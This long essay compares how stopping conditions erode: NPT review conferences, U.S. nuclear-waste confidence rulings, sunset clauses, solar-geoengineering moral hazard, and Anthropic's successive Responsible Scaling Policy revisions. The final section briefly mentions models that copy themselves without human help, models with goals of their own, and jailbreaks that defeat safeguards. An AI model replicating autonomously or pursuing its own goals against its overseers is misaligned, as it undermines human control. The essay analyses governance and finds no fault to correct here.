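The review conferences worked for a while. In 2000 the members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and in 2010 on 22 actions. The next three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document.

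The immediate disputes behind these failures were about things other than disarmament, so the failures don't by themselves show how disarmament is going. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia objected in 2022 to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it had occupied. In 2026 Iran would not accept a sentence about its nuclear programme, and the United States would not agree to remove the sentence.

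The 2026 drafts reveal more than the deadlock does. The first was 13 pages long and the last was eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened, including criticism of modernisation, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, which disagreed about much else, worked together to remove specific commitments.

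The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the final draft. If Iran had accepted it too, the conference would have counted as a success, even though the draft called for little more than "constructive dialogue" from the nuclear powers. A consensus rule lets the governments under review veto any finding that they have failed. Reviewers may then produce a weak document or none, and the public learns little from either about whether disarmament has stalled.

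The failure had no consequences. Izumi Nakamitsu, the senior United Nations official for disarmament, urged members to take three failures in a row "very seriously" and reminded them that their legal obligations remained. The next review conference will be in 2031, and the five powers keep their weapons in the meantime.

Some states without nuclear weapons have reached their own verdict through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021 and bans the weapons outright for its members. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that members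 adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus.

Those members could agree partly because none of them had to give up a weapon, so defenders of deterrence may discount their verdict. But the members also live with the danger of a war they could not prevent, and people who bear a risk are entitled to a view on how long it should last. Their conference can reach a judgment but has no power over the arsenals. Most of the weapons belong to members of the older treaty, whose conference can't agree on a judgment.

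The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without any tangible outcome, so the new promise could count as ending the stall only if progress is measured by effort rather than results.

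One detail of Xi's statement before the meeting favours the hopeful reading. China has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but the statement left that condition out, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China may have meant this as an opening to talks, or the omission may not have been significant. A proposal with numbers from any of the three countries would help to show which reading is right.

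Outsiders are also losing the means to check whether disarmament is progressing. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would no longer publish the size of its arsenal. The end of New START removed the declarations analysts had once used to count American and Russian deployments. Governments that withhold these numbers can hardly expect the public to trust that disarmament is on course.

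### Confidence in a repository

American regulators faced a simpler question, because the decision to build a repository for nuclear waste did not depend on a hostile power. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and federal policy has long been to bury it permanently. In 1977 environmentalists asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to stop licensing them until it could establish that safe disposal was possible. The commission refused, but said it would not keep issuing licences unless it had reasonable confidence that the country could and would dispose of the waste safely in due course.

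That was a conditional permission with a stated default: without confidence, there would be no more licences. In 1979 a federal appeals court made the condition more precise. It told the Commission to consider whether there would be somewhere to send the fuel by 2007 to 2009, when the licences of the two plants in the case would expire. The Commission answered in 1984 and revised its answer three times:

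| Year of decision | When the Commission expected a repository | Storage it considered after a reactor's licensed life |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | No date in the rule | 60 years, 160 years and indefinitely |

Between 1984 and 1990 the expected date for the repository moved back by at least sixteen years. The Energy Department, which was responsible for the repository, had just postponed its own target to 2010, so the Commission could hardly keep to 2009. At the same time, the Commission decided to review its confidence every ten years instead of every five, even though its first forecast had just failed.

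The forecast soon became harder to defend. Congress had told the Energy Department in 1987 to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department applied in 2008 for a licence to build there, then tried to withdraw the application in 2010. That December the Commission found that a repository would be available "when necessary". Nothing could prove this finding wrong, because however late the repository was, the Commission could say the country did not need it yet.

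In June 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington struck the finding down. The judges held that the Commission had not considered the environmental effects of never having a repository, or properly examined the risks of leaks and fires during sixty years of storage. They observed that the Commission seemed to have no long-term plan other than hoping for a repository.

The Commission then suspended final decisions on licences that depended on the finding, while existing reactors kept running. Two years later, the Commission adopted a new rule based on a study of three cases: fuel stays in storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for another century after that, or indefinitely. The study assumed that people would keep guarding the fuel and would replace the storage casks about once a century. The same court upheld the rule in 2016.

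A defender of the Commission can argue that it learned something and replaced a poor condition with a better one, like the engineer who discovers that steel plates will make an old bridge strong enough. Steel and concrete casks had held spent fuel safely for decades, so the safety of people living near reactors no longer depended on when politicians agreed on a burial site. Refusing new licences also would not have removed existing fuel.

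The history also suggests a less flattering explanation, because the Commission changed its condition whenever the existing one was about to fail or a court had rejected it. In 1977 the condition was confidence in disposal, but by 2014 the Commission could license reactors on an analysis that included the case in which disposal never happens. The evidence about casks supports storage for some decades, but not the assumption that governments in every future century will pay for new casks.

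The United States still has no permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. In June 2025 the Supreme Court left in place the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licence for a private temporary store in Texas, because the challengers had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. The justices did not decide whether the Commission had the power to license it.

The licensing pause after 2012 shows what ending a practice by default can achieve. For decades the Commission had avoided asking what would happen if no repository came, but it answered that question within about two years once its licensing depended on the answer. The pause did not produce a repository, because the Commission had no power to build one. Congress and the Energy Department had that power, and the pause affected them very little.

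A separate deadline had the same weakness. Federal law and contracts with the power companies required the Energy Department to begin taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. It missed the date and the companies sued. The government has since paid them billions of dollars in damages, but the money comes from a general federal fund for legal judgments, not from the department's budget.

### Whether expiry dates end anything

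A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters then have to assemble a majority for renewal, instead of opponents having to assemble one for repeal. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen has argued that such clauses give legislators a chance to use what they have learned since they first voted.

Temporary laws often become lasting ones. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after bombings in Birmingham killed 21 people. It kept renewing or re-enacting the powers for a quarter of a century, then replaced them with a permanent law in 2000.

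In the late 1970s and early 1980s, most American states passed sunset laws that required periodic reviews of public agencies. Reviewers closed few important agencies, and some states later dropped or suspended the system because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept it and has abolished dozens of agencies, many of them small. Rebecca Kysar, who studied expiry dates in the American tax code, argued that such dates can even do harm, because each renewal gives interest groups another chance to lobby and politicians another chance to collect donations.

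Laws with expiry dates do sometimes lapse. Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. It extended those two several times, and they lapsed in March 2020 when the two chambers could not agree on a renewal. A 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic rifles expired on schedule in 2004.

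So an expiry date by itself seems to end a measure mainly when its supporters can no longer assemble a majority. Reformers hoped for more, but this still matters when progress has stalled. A practice that continues by default can outlast its support because its opponents need a majority to end it, whereas one with an expiry date ends if the two sides deadlock.

Deadlock ends a safeguard just as effectively if the safeguard has an expiry date. New START and the ban on rifles both had one, and in both cases the restriction lapsed while the weapons remained. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have had the same defect if its members had extended it for a fixed period in 1995. Whoever writes a temporary permission should set an expiry date for the permission and let the restrictions continue until somebody replaces them.

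### Choosing the measure, the default and the judge

A condition based on effort is the easiest for officials to meet, since three presidents can quickly announce a dialogue. A condition based on expected results suits a public danger better, but only if the forecast includes a date by which events could prove it wrong, and the Commission's "when necessary" gave no date.

A practical test for disarmament might require the number of usable warheads to fall from each review to the next. The nuclear powers would have failed it between January 2025 and January 2026. They could reply that much of the increase came from a new estimate of Russia's stockpile, which would be a reason to allow a margin of error and to judge over five years instead of one. The test should also fail any government that stops publishing its figures, because otherwise the governments with the worst records would gain the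 most from secrecy.

The body that runs a practice should not also decide whether the practice's exit condition has failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was not dishonest, but a finding of no confidence would have obliged it to stop a large part of its own work. An outside court, which had no such stake, asked the question that the Commission had left out. An AI developer that decides whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold is in a position similar to the Commission's.

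Outsiders have limits too. The appeals court could rule only on whether the Commission had studied the consequences properly, and the International Court of Justice had no way to enforce its opinion. Judges also know less about missiles or fuel casks than the people who manage them, and they have no mandate to weigh the benefits of deterrence or electricity for a whole country.

Dividing the task would solve part of this problem. An independent body could report whether the practice had met the stated measure. If it had not, the permission would lapse unless elected politicians voted publicly to renew it. They might well renew it, as the record of sunset clauses suggests, but they could not do so through silence or by weakening a draft in private.

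When progress stalls, the people responsible for it should lose something they want to keep but can safely give up. Money for new warheads meets both requirements, but deterrence itself can't be given up safely. The 1998 deadline for nuclear waste would have put more pressure on the Energy Department if the damages for missing it had come out of the department's own budget, although the department could still have blamed Congress.

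## Whether a temporary measure delays its own replacement

When progress toward a replacement stalls, the cause may be unclear, and sometimes the temporary measure is part of it. Suppose a road authority props up a weak bridge until it can build a new one. Drivers stop complaining, so councillors turn to other problems. The firm that inspects the props lobbies to keep its contract. The props use up money that would have paid for new piers. Officials in the next county see that the props work and put off replacing their own weak bridge.

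Each of these causes of delay needs its own remedy. The authority could keep the construction money in a separate fund, but drivers would still lose interest in a danger they no longer notice. It could pay the inspection firm a bonus when the new bridge opens, but the next county would still copy the props.

Critics of temporary measures often call this problem moral hazard. Strictly, that term means that people take less care when something protects them from the consequences. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* argues that "crowding out" is a better name when merely discussing a measure weakens other efforts.

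Defenders of temporary measures argue that such measures help bring about their own replacement. If the bridge were not propped up, the authority might have to close it at once and spend its budget on ferries, leaving nothing for a new one. When the exit depends on an agreement between rivals, a temporary measure may also make them feel safe enough to sign it.

A measure that delays its exit can still be worth having. Suppose the bridge without props has a 2 per cent chance of collapse each year, and the authority would replace it in ten years. The chance of a collapse before then is about 18 per cent. If props cut the annual chance to 0.5 per cent, the authority could take forty years to replace the bridge before the total risk reached the same level. With props, drivers would still be safer overall if replacement were delayed by five years, but worse off if it were delayed by fifty. A critic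 therefore has to show both that the props delay replacement and by how long.

### Buying time with solar geoengineering

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere, imitating the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the world by about half a degree. *The Geoengineering Put*, by the economists Hartzmark and Shue (2026), cites estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion a year at full scale, a small fraction of the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

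Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while particles sprayed to cool the planet fall out within a year or two. If the spraying stopped, the warming it had masked would return much faster than ordinary climate change occurs. The oceans would also keep getting more acidic while the spraying continued. Supporters therefore usually present geoengineering as a temporary measure to hold off the worst warming while countries cut their emissions.

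The philosophers Neuber and Ott analysed this argument in 2020. They concluded that it could justify geoengineering only as part of a climate policy that met six requirements:

1. The policy's goal is desirable.
2. The policy would reach that goal.
3. The geoengineering would end.
4. Countries would cut emissions by at least as much as they would without it.
5. No better policy is available.
6. The policy breaks no general moral constraint, including the need for fair international control.

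Neuber and Ott included the word "only" in their conditions for geoengineering, which John Paul II did not do for deterrence, so they forbid geoengineering if any requirement fails. They thought the evidence on whether geoengineering would weaken emission cuts was uncertain, and they doubted that governments would agree on fair control.

How long geoengineering would last depends on how fast emissions fall. Neuber and Ott examined a proposal to use just enough of it to slow warming to 0.1 °C a decade. The programme would last about 40 years if countries cut emissions enough to keep warming below 2 °C, 160 years with more moderate cuts, and about 800 years with very high emissions. Neuber and Ott considered 160 years unacceptable because nobody can guarantee that governments will manage a programme responsibly for that long. They called it a "fatal irony" that geoengineering might be permissible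 only where the world hardly needed it. This may be too harsh, because many people would suffer from several decades of warming even with rapid cuts, and Neuber and Ott accept that geoengineering could be justified in that case.

The argument for geoengineering as a temporary measure contains a tension. People want it because they doubt that governments will cut emissions quickly, but they call it temporary because they expect governments to cut emissions. A defender could reply that governments may be slow for twenty years and quicker afterwards. That is consistent, but it needs a reason to expect later governments to do better, such as a steady fall in the price of clean energy.

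Hartzmark and Shue built an economic model that includes both the time gained by geoengineering and the effort it discourages. In the model, the world starts geoengineering when carbon dioxide reaches 512 parts per million, up from 427 today, and then prevents any further warming. The programme has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of ending permanently.

Under the main assumptions, the prospect of geoengineering raises the value of fossil fuel companies today by 6.5 per cent. It also lowers the best carbon price, which equals the harm done by an extra tonne of emissions, by about 3.4 per cent. Inventors then have less to gain from finding a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the average wait for that breakthrough rises from 49 years to 50. People are still better off overall, because a breakthrough often arrives before the world has to start geoengineering, and if it doesn't,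 the cooling prevents decades of damage.

A one-year delay is small, but that estimate depends on how strongly the model assumes inventors respond to prices. The model also assumes a planner who always sets the best carbon price, so it leaves out oil companies that lobby for a lower one.

The risk that a geoengineering programme will fail can restore some of the pressure to end it. At 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the best carbon price would be $121 a tonne without geoengineering and $33 with a programme that could never fail. The risk of failure pushes the price back up as the warming masked by the programme grows. But the reward for inventing carbon removal stays lower than it would be without geoengineering until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million. If the concentration rose by 3 parts per million a year, the world would by then have relied on the programme for about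 65 years.

### Gardiner on arming the future

Some scientists want only research on geoengineering for now. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen wrote that cutting emissions was "by far the preferred way" to deal with climate change, but he called the hope of it "a pious wish". The argument for starting research now is that if governments keep failing to cut emissions, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Geoengineering would be the lesser evil, but nobody could choose it without earlier research.

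The philosopher Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, objects that the case for researching geoengineering in preparation for an emergency assumes the research will not make that emergency more likely. If politicians relax because they expect a remedy, the research helps to cause the disaster it was meant to prepare for. Large projects also create institutions whose job is to promote them, and people don't like to abandon what they have already paid for. Gardiner therefore doubts that scientists could research geoengineering and leave the decision about using it entirely open.

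He also points out other ways to prepare. A crash programme to develop cheap clean energy might prevent the emergency, and a reserve of solar panels or a plan for refugees would help if it came anyway.

Another of Gardiner's objections would hold even if research delayed nothing. Later generations would probably face the emergency, and the present generation would have caused it by failing to cut emissions. Someone who puts other people in danger through a moral failure usually owes them more than a bad way to escape it. Gardiner suggests that the present generation might owe a large compensation fund, or might have to take graver risks itself. It would owe still more if it let the crisis grow partly because it knew others could fall back on geoengineering.

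He imagines a family that prepares for climate chaos by building a fortified camp and training its children for combat. If the chaos came, fighting to survive might be the lesser evil. But a family that devoted itself to the camp now would be evading its responsibility to help prevent the chaos.

These arguments show that a government can't count its geoengineering research as progress on emissions. They don't show that the research is wrong, since people facing famine in 2070 would probably want it as well as the compensation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* goes further, arguing that opponents of the research increase the risks from both climate change and geoengineering. For example, a desperate government could start spraying without knowing the side effects.

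### Experiments on people who learn about geoengineering

If the prospect of geoengineering makes people complacent, those who have just read about it should do less to cut emissions. Merk and two colleagues tested this online in Germany in 2015 (*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, 2016). They gave 658 people €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which cost €1 each and paid for a cut of 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. One group read about climate change and bought 4.00 offsets on average. A second group also read about spraying particles into the stratosphere and bought 4.59. A third group read extra material on future climate change instead, as a control for text length, and bought 4.22.

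Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for other factors, people who had read about geoengineering bought about 0.8 more offsets than the first group, a statistically significant difference. But the factors included people's sense of moral obligation and their faith in offsets, which the researchers measured after people read the texts. If the texts changed those attitudes, the adjustment could have distorted the result. The researchers also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for finishing too quickly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reading about geoengineering did not greatly reduce people's efforts than that it increased them.

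In April 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago ran a larger experiment with 2,509 Americans and published their plan in advance. They randomly assigned people to read about geoengineering, cutting emissions, both or neither, then asked them to rate eight policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. None of the texts had a statistically significant effect on average support, but those who read about geoengineering became less confident that technology could solve the problem without large emission cuts. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, who used real money and a representative sample of 2,284 Americans, also found no significant effect on support for emission cuts.

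*Navigating Plan C*, from the geoengineering information site SRM360, reports that one study did find a fall in support for emission cuts when researchers described geoengineering as a "great solution" that left little else to do, but not when they described it neutrally. This exception is worrying because a company selling the technology would have a strong incentive to advertise it that way.

In a laboratory game, players faced a shared climate risk and decided how much to invest in cutting emissions. When they could also deploy geoengineering, they invested more on average. Perhaps they wanted to make geoengineering unnecessary, or to stop other players from using too much of it.

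### What the experiments can't show about governments and firms

These experiments mostly tested whether individuals feel less urgency. Participants had no oilfields to protect, national budget to divide or military rival. Corry (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, made a similar objection to the Chicago experiment. He thought it was a huge leap to conclude that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research, because this assumes that public opinion is a key factor in whether geoengineering weakens emission cuts, which he doubted.

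*The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry 2024) reports a survey of people closer to those decisions, 871 delegates to the United Nations climate conferences of 2021 and 2022. About 46 per cent expected that adding geoengineering to the formal talks would make the world less likely to meet its emission targets under the Paris Agreement. About 80 per cent thought that if one country began to develop the capacity, at least one other would start a similar programme. Only about 4 per cent of the people invited took part, and their answers were predictions about something no government had yet done. Still, the delegates knew how climate negotiations work, and many expected political distraction and copying by rivals, two kinds of delay that the experiments with individuals could not test well.

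Companies have also begun to invest in geoengineering. Chalmin, who writes for the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, reports that funding almost tripled in 2025 and that the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million for outdoor experiments. Investors in such a company have a reason to want governments to use its product and keep using it. But this doesn't show that they have slowed emission cuts, or that their money would otherwise have gone to clean energy.

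Even decades of geoengineering might not show whether it delays emissions cuts because, as SRM360's *Facts and Myths* explains, nobody could compare the same world with and without it. People once feared that measures to adapt to climate change, such as sea walls, would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and researchers still can't tell whether they did.

### Deterrence and disarmament

Critics of nuclear deterrence believe it delays disarmament in several ways. They say that decades without a nuclear war make the danger seem remote, and that people at weapons laboratories have jobs and budgets to defend. Pope Francis objected to the money spent on nuclear weapons, and the Vatican argued in 2014 that deterrence encouraged other countries to build them. Critics of safety-minded AI developers similarly say that these developers speed up a race.

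Defenders can answer that deterrence does not make disarmament impossible, because the deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals, mostly in the 1990s, came while the United States and Russia were still deterring each other.

But they do not show that deterrence caused the cuts. The Cold War ended at about the same time, which made both governments less afraid of each other and more willing to reduce their arsenals. As Michael May pointed out, the superpowers also had far more weapons than deterrence probably required, so they could give up most of them without relying on deterrence any less.

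The years since then don't clearly support the critics either. Governments have kept relying on deterrence while disarmament has stalled, but hostility could explain both, because a government that distrusts its rival wants to keep its weapons and is reluctant to sign a treaty. If hostility is the main cause, renouncing deterrence might not restart the talks.

Deterrence could also help with early cuts and obstruct later ones. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each, they can accept a treaty with imperfect inspections, because a rival that hid 50 would gain very little. If both have promised to keep none, a hidden stock of 50 could decide a war. Each government might then insist on keeping some weapons in case the other cheats. The cuts of the 1990s are therefore weak evidence about whether deterrence would allow the nuclear powers to give up their last few hundred warheads.

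### How to recognise a measure that delays its exit

A road authority with a hundred similar weak bridges could test whether temporary props delay replacement by installing them on fifty, chosen at random. If those fifty then took longer to replace than the others, the props would be causing a delay. Nobody can run this experiment on the climate or on nuclear powers, but other observations would help.

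The expected time until a temporary measure is replaced should shrink as the years pass. If an authority props up an old bridge and expects to open the new one in ten years, but five years later still expects to need ten more, the props may be one reason. An investigator could check whether work on the new bridge slowed after the props went in, and whether work also slowed on replacements for comparable bridges without props. Without that comparison, a flood or a fall in the price of steel could make the props seem to have caused more or less delay than they did.

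The world's dependence on the measure should also eventually shrink. A geoengineering programme that was working as a temporary measure would need to provide more cooling at first, then less each year as countries stopped adding carbon dioxide and began to remove it. If the cooling needed grew every decade, the end of the programme would be getting further away, even if every government had a plan to cut emissions. For deterrence, the signs of growing dependence would be new purposes for the weapons and new missiles that governments expect to keep in service long after the date they give for disarmament.

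Budgets and lobbying would help to show why a delay was happening. If funding for clean energy fell as funding for geoengineering rose, the geoengineering programme might be diverting the money, unless a recession or a change of government explained the fall. A geoengineering company that campaigned against a carbon price would be acting as a vested interest. The case for calling it one would be weaker if it campaigned for a carbon price, or agreed to be paid less for each year that emissions failed to fall. If rivals copied the measure but not the work towards ending it, that would be evidence that the measure was spreading the delay.

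An interruption can help show whether a temporary measure is delaying its own replacement. The pause in reactor licensing after 2012, for example, led American regulators to answer a question they had long avoided. If work on an exit speeds up whenever the measure stops and slows again when it resumes, the measure is probably reducing the pressure to finish that work. If the work also stops because everyone is busy with the emergency, the measure was probably giving people useful time to do it.

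The people in charge can make all these comparisons easier by publishing a forecast before they begin. A road authority should say when it expects to open the new bridge with the props and when it would expect to without them. If it waits until the bridge is late, it will have a reason to claim that the work would have taken just as long without the props.

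## How frontier AI developers have written and rewritten their stopping conditions

Some AI developers have set trigger levels of ability for their models, called capability thresholds, much as British engineers set trigger levels for weak bridges. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply stated safeguards or halt if a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have adopted one since.

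Anthropic's case for continuing depends on its safeguards keeping up with its models, so engineers can improve the safeguards every month and still make no progress if the models advance just as fast.

### The pause promised in 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 the next level of risk. If a model knew enough biology to help somebody make a dangerous weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

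Anthropic's policy had a default that the bishops' letter on deterrence lacked, but the default had an exception. Williams and Freund found that version 1.0 of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, version 2.0 widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment was conditional in principle, but that many people took the pause to be binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

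Anthropic also left the higher levels largely undefined. It later explained that it had expected some of the strongest safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped that by the time its models needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help. The case for continuing therefore depended partly, from the beginning, on progress that Anthropic did not control.

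### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's first missed deadline was minor. It had promised to evaluate its models every three months, and it finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. American nuclear regulators had similarly doubled the time between their reviews after their first forecast failed. But Anthropic itself disclosed the missed deadline, and it gave a plausible reason for the change: the short interval made its teams test often instead of testing well.

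The same revision also changed the response to a model that can copy itself and adapt without human help, from stricter safeguards in version 1.0 to further tests in version 2.0. Anthropic had come to think that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protection.

Another promise lapsed in May 2025, when Anthropic treated its new model Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that version 1.0 of the policy had committed the company to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred Obsolete to the October 2024 revision.

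The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that Anthropic later decided, in March 2025, not to keep a commitment of this kind. It reasoned that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. That reason may well be right, but the old promise would have forced Anthropic to define the next safeguards before it needed them.

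Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 safeguards in the same month that it activated them. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards) than from an insider who stole it.

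Despite these changes, the if-then commitment had some effect. Anthropic built classifiers to meet its own standard, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The commitment worked for safeguards that one company could build at a reasonable cost.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explained how it had dealt with them. Two weeks later Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling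 Policy, which dropped the threshold, the requirement to make an affirmative case and the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

1. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous.
2. The political climate had turned against regulation.
3. A single company could hardly achieve the safeguards required at the higher levels.

The evidence on biological risk is ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But this doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. Such trials take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time a trial ends.

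This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't require a company to give up its stopping conditions. In doubtful cases, Anthropic had treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and the company could have continued to do so. The company complained that its own doubt was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic had hoped crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but it found they had moved slowly and now cared more about competition and growth. It still thought governments could be persuaded, but called this "a long-term project".

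To illustrate the third reason, Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft. RAND's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". But as Williams and Freund note, the standard Anthropic moved out of its own commitments was SL4, one step lower. The study is therefore weaker support than it looks, because the impossibility of SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach, though SL4 may have been very expensive.

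Anthropic also argued more generally that the total danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its influence. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic says it knew in 2023 about the most important of these reasons, that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It had forecast that governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards, and that forecast was wrong. Someone who thinks that permission to continue depends on progress would say that Anthropic should then have paused, as it had promised. Anthropic instead concluded that pausing alone could make the world less safe and that it should no longer promise to do it. This reasoning is much closer to Quinlan's view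 of deterrence than to the bishops'.

### What Anthropic now promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer show that even top-tier states could not steal or misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm, and that the developer's own chief executive could not bypass the rules. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

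Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it publicly grades its own progress. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will try not to lower one simply because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met two goals, both of which measured effort rather than results. It had launched ambitious research projects on security and written an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out.

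The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify them. It must disclose if a model poses a serious risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead.

If the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The report must also compare rivals' safeguards with Anthropic's, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A company that says it must continue because of its rivals therefore has to show that it is trying to change the situation it cites.

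The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Trustees are still better judges than executives whose product is waiting for release. But the Board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could abolish the rule that gives the Trust a say over marginal risk even if the Trust disagreed.

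In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those it concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

In one, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

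In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model without adequate safeguards. If its nearest rival is two years behind, it must wait, but only until the rival has nearly caught up. If three rivals are level with it and all are careful, it must wait until it is as careful as they are. If one of the three isn't careful, or Anthropic can't tell how careful that one is, it has promised no delay. It may usually be unable to tell, since companies keep their safeguards and unfinished models secret.

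Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals resembles the offer open to the five nuclear states in the earlier example. The difference is that those states would have had inspectors, while Anthropic has to rely on what its competitors choose to show.

The company also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive, though not necessarily to delay in order to do so. It says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but nobody could show that it had broken this commitment, because it describes only the company's attitude.

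### When AI speeds up AI research

The threshold that matters most in version 3.4 concerns AI that does the work of AI researchers. If models speed up the building of better models, every other danger could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for it. Anthropic has redefined this threshold several times:

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, with a separate, higher threshold for dramatically faster progress |
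| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, measured by what models can do and not by how much researchers produce |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A doubling of the actual pace of progress, so AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere doesn't count |

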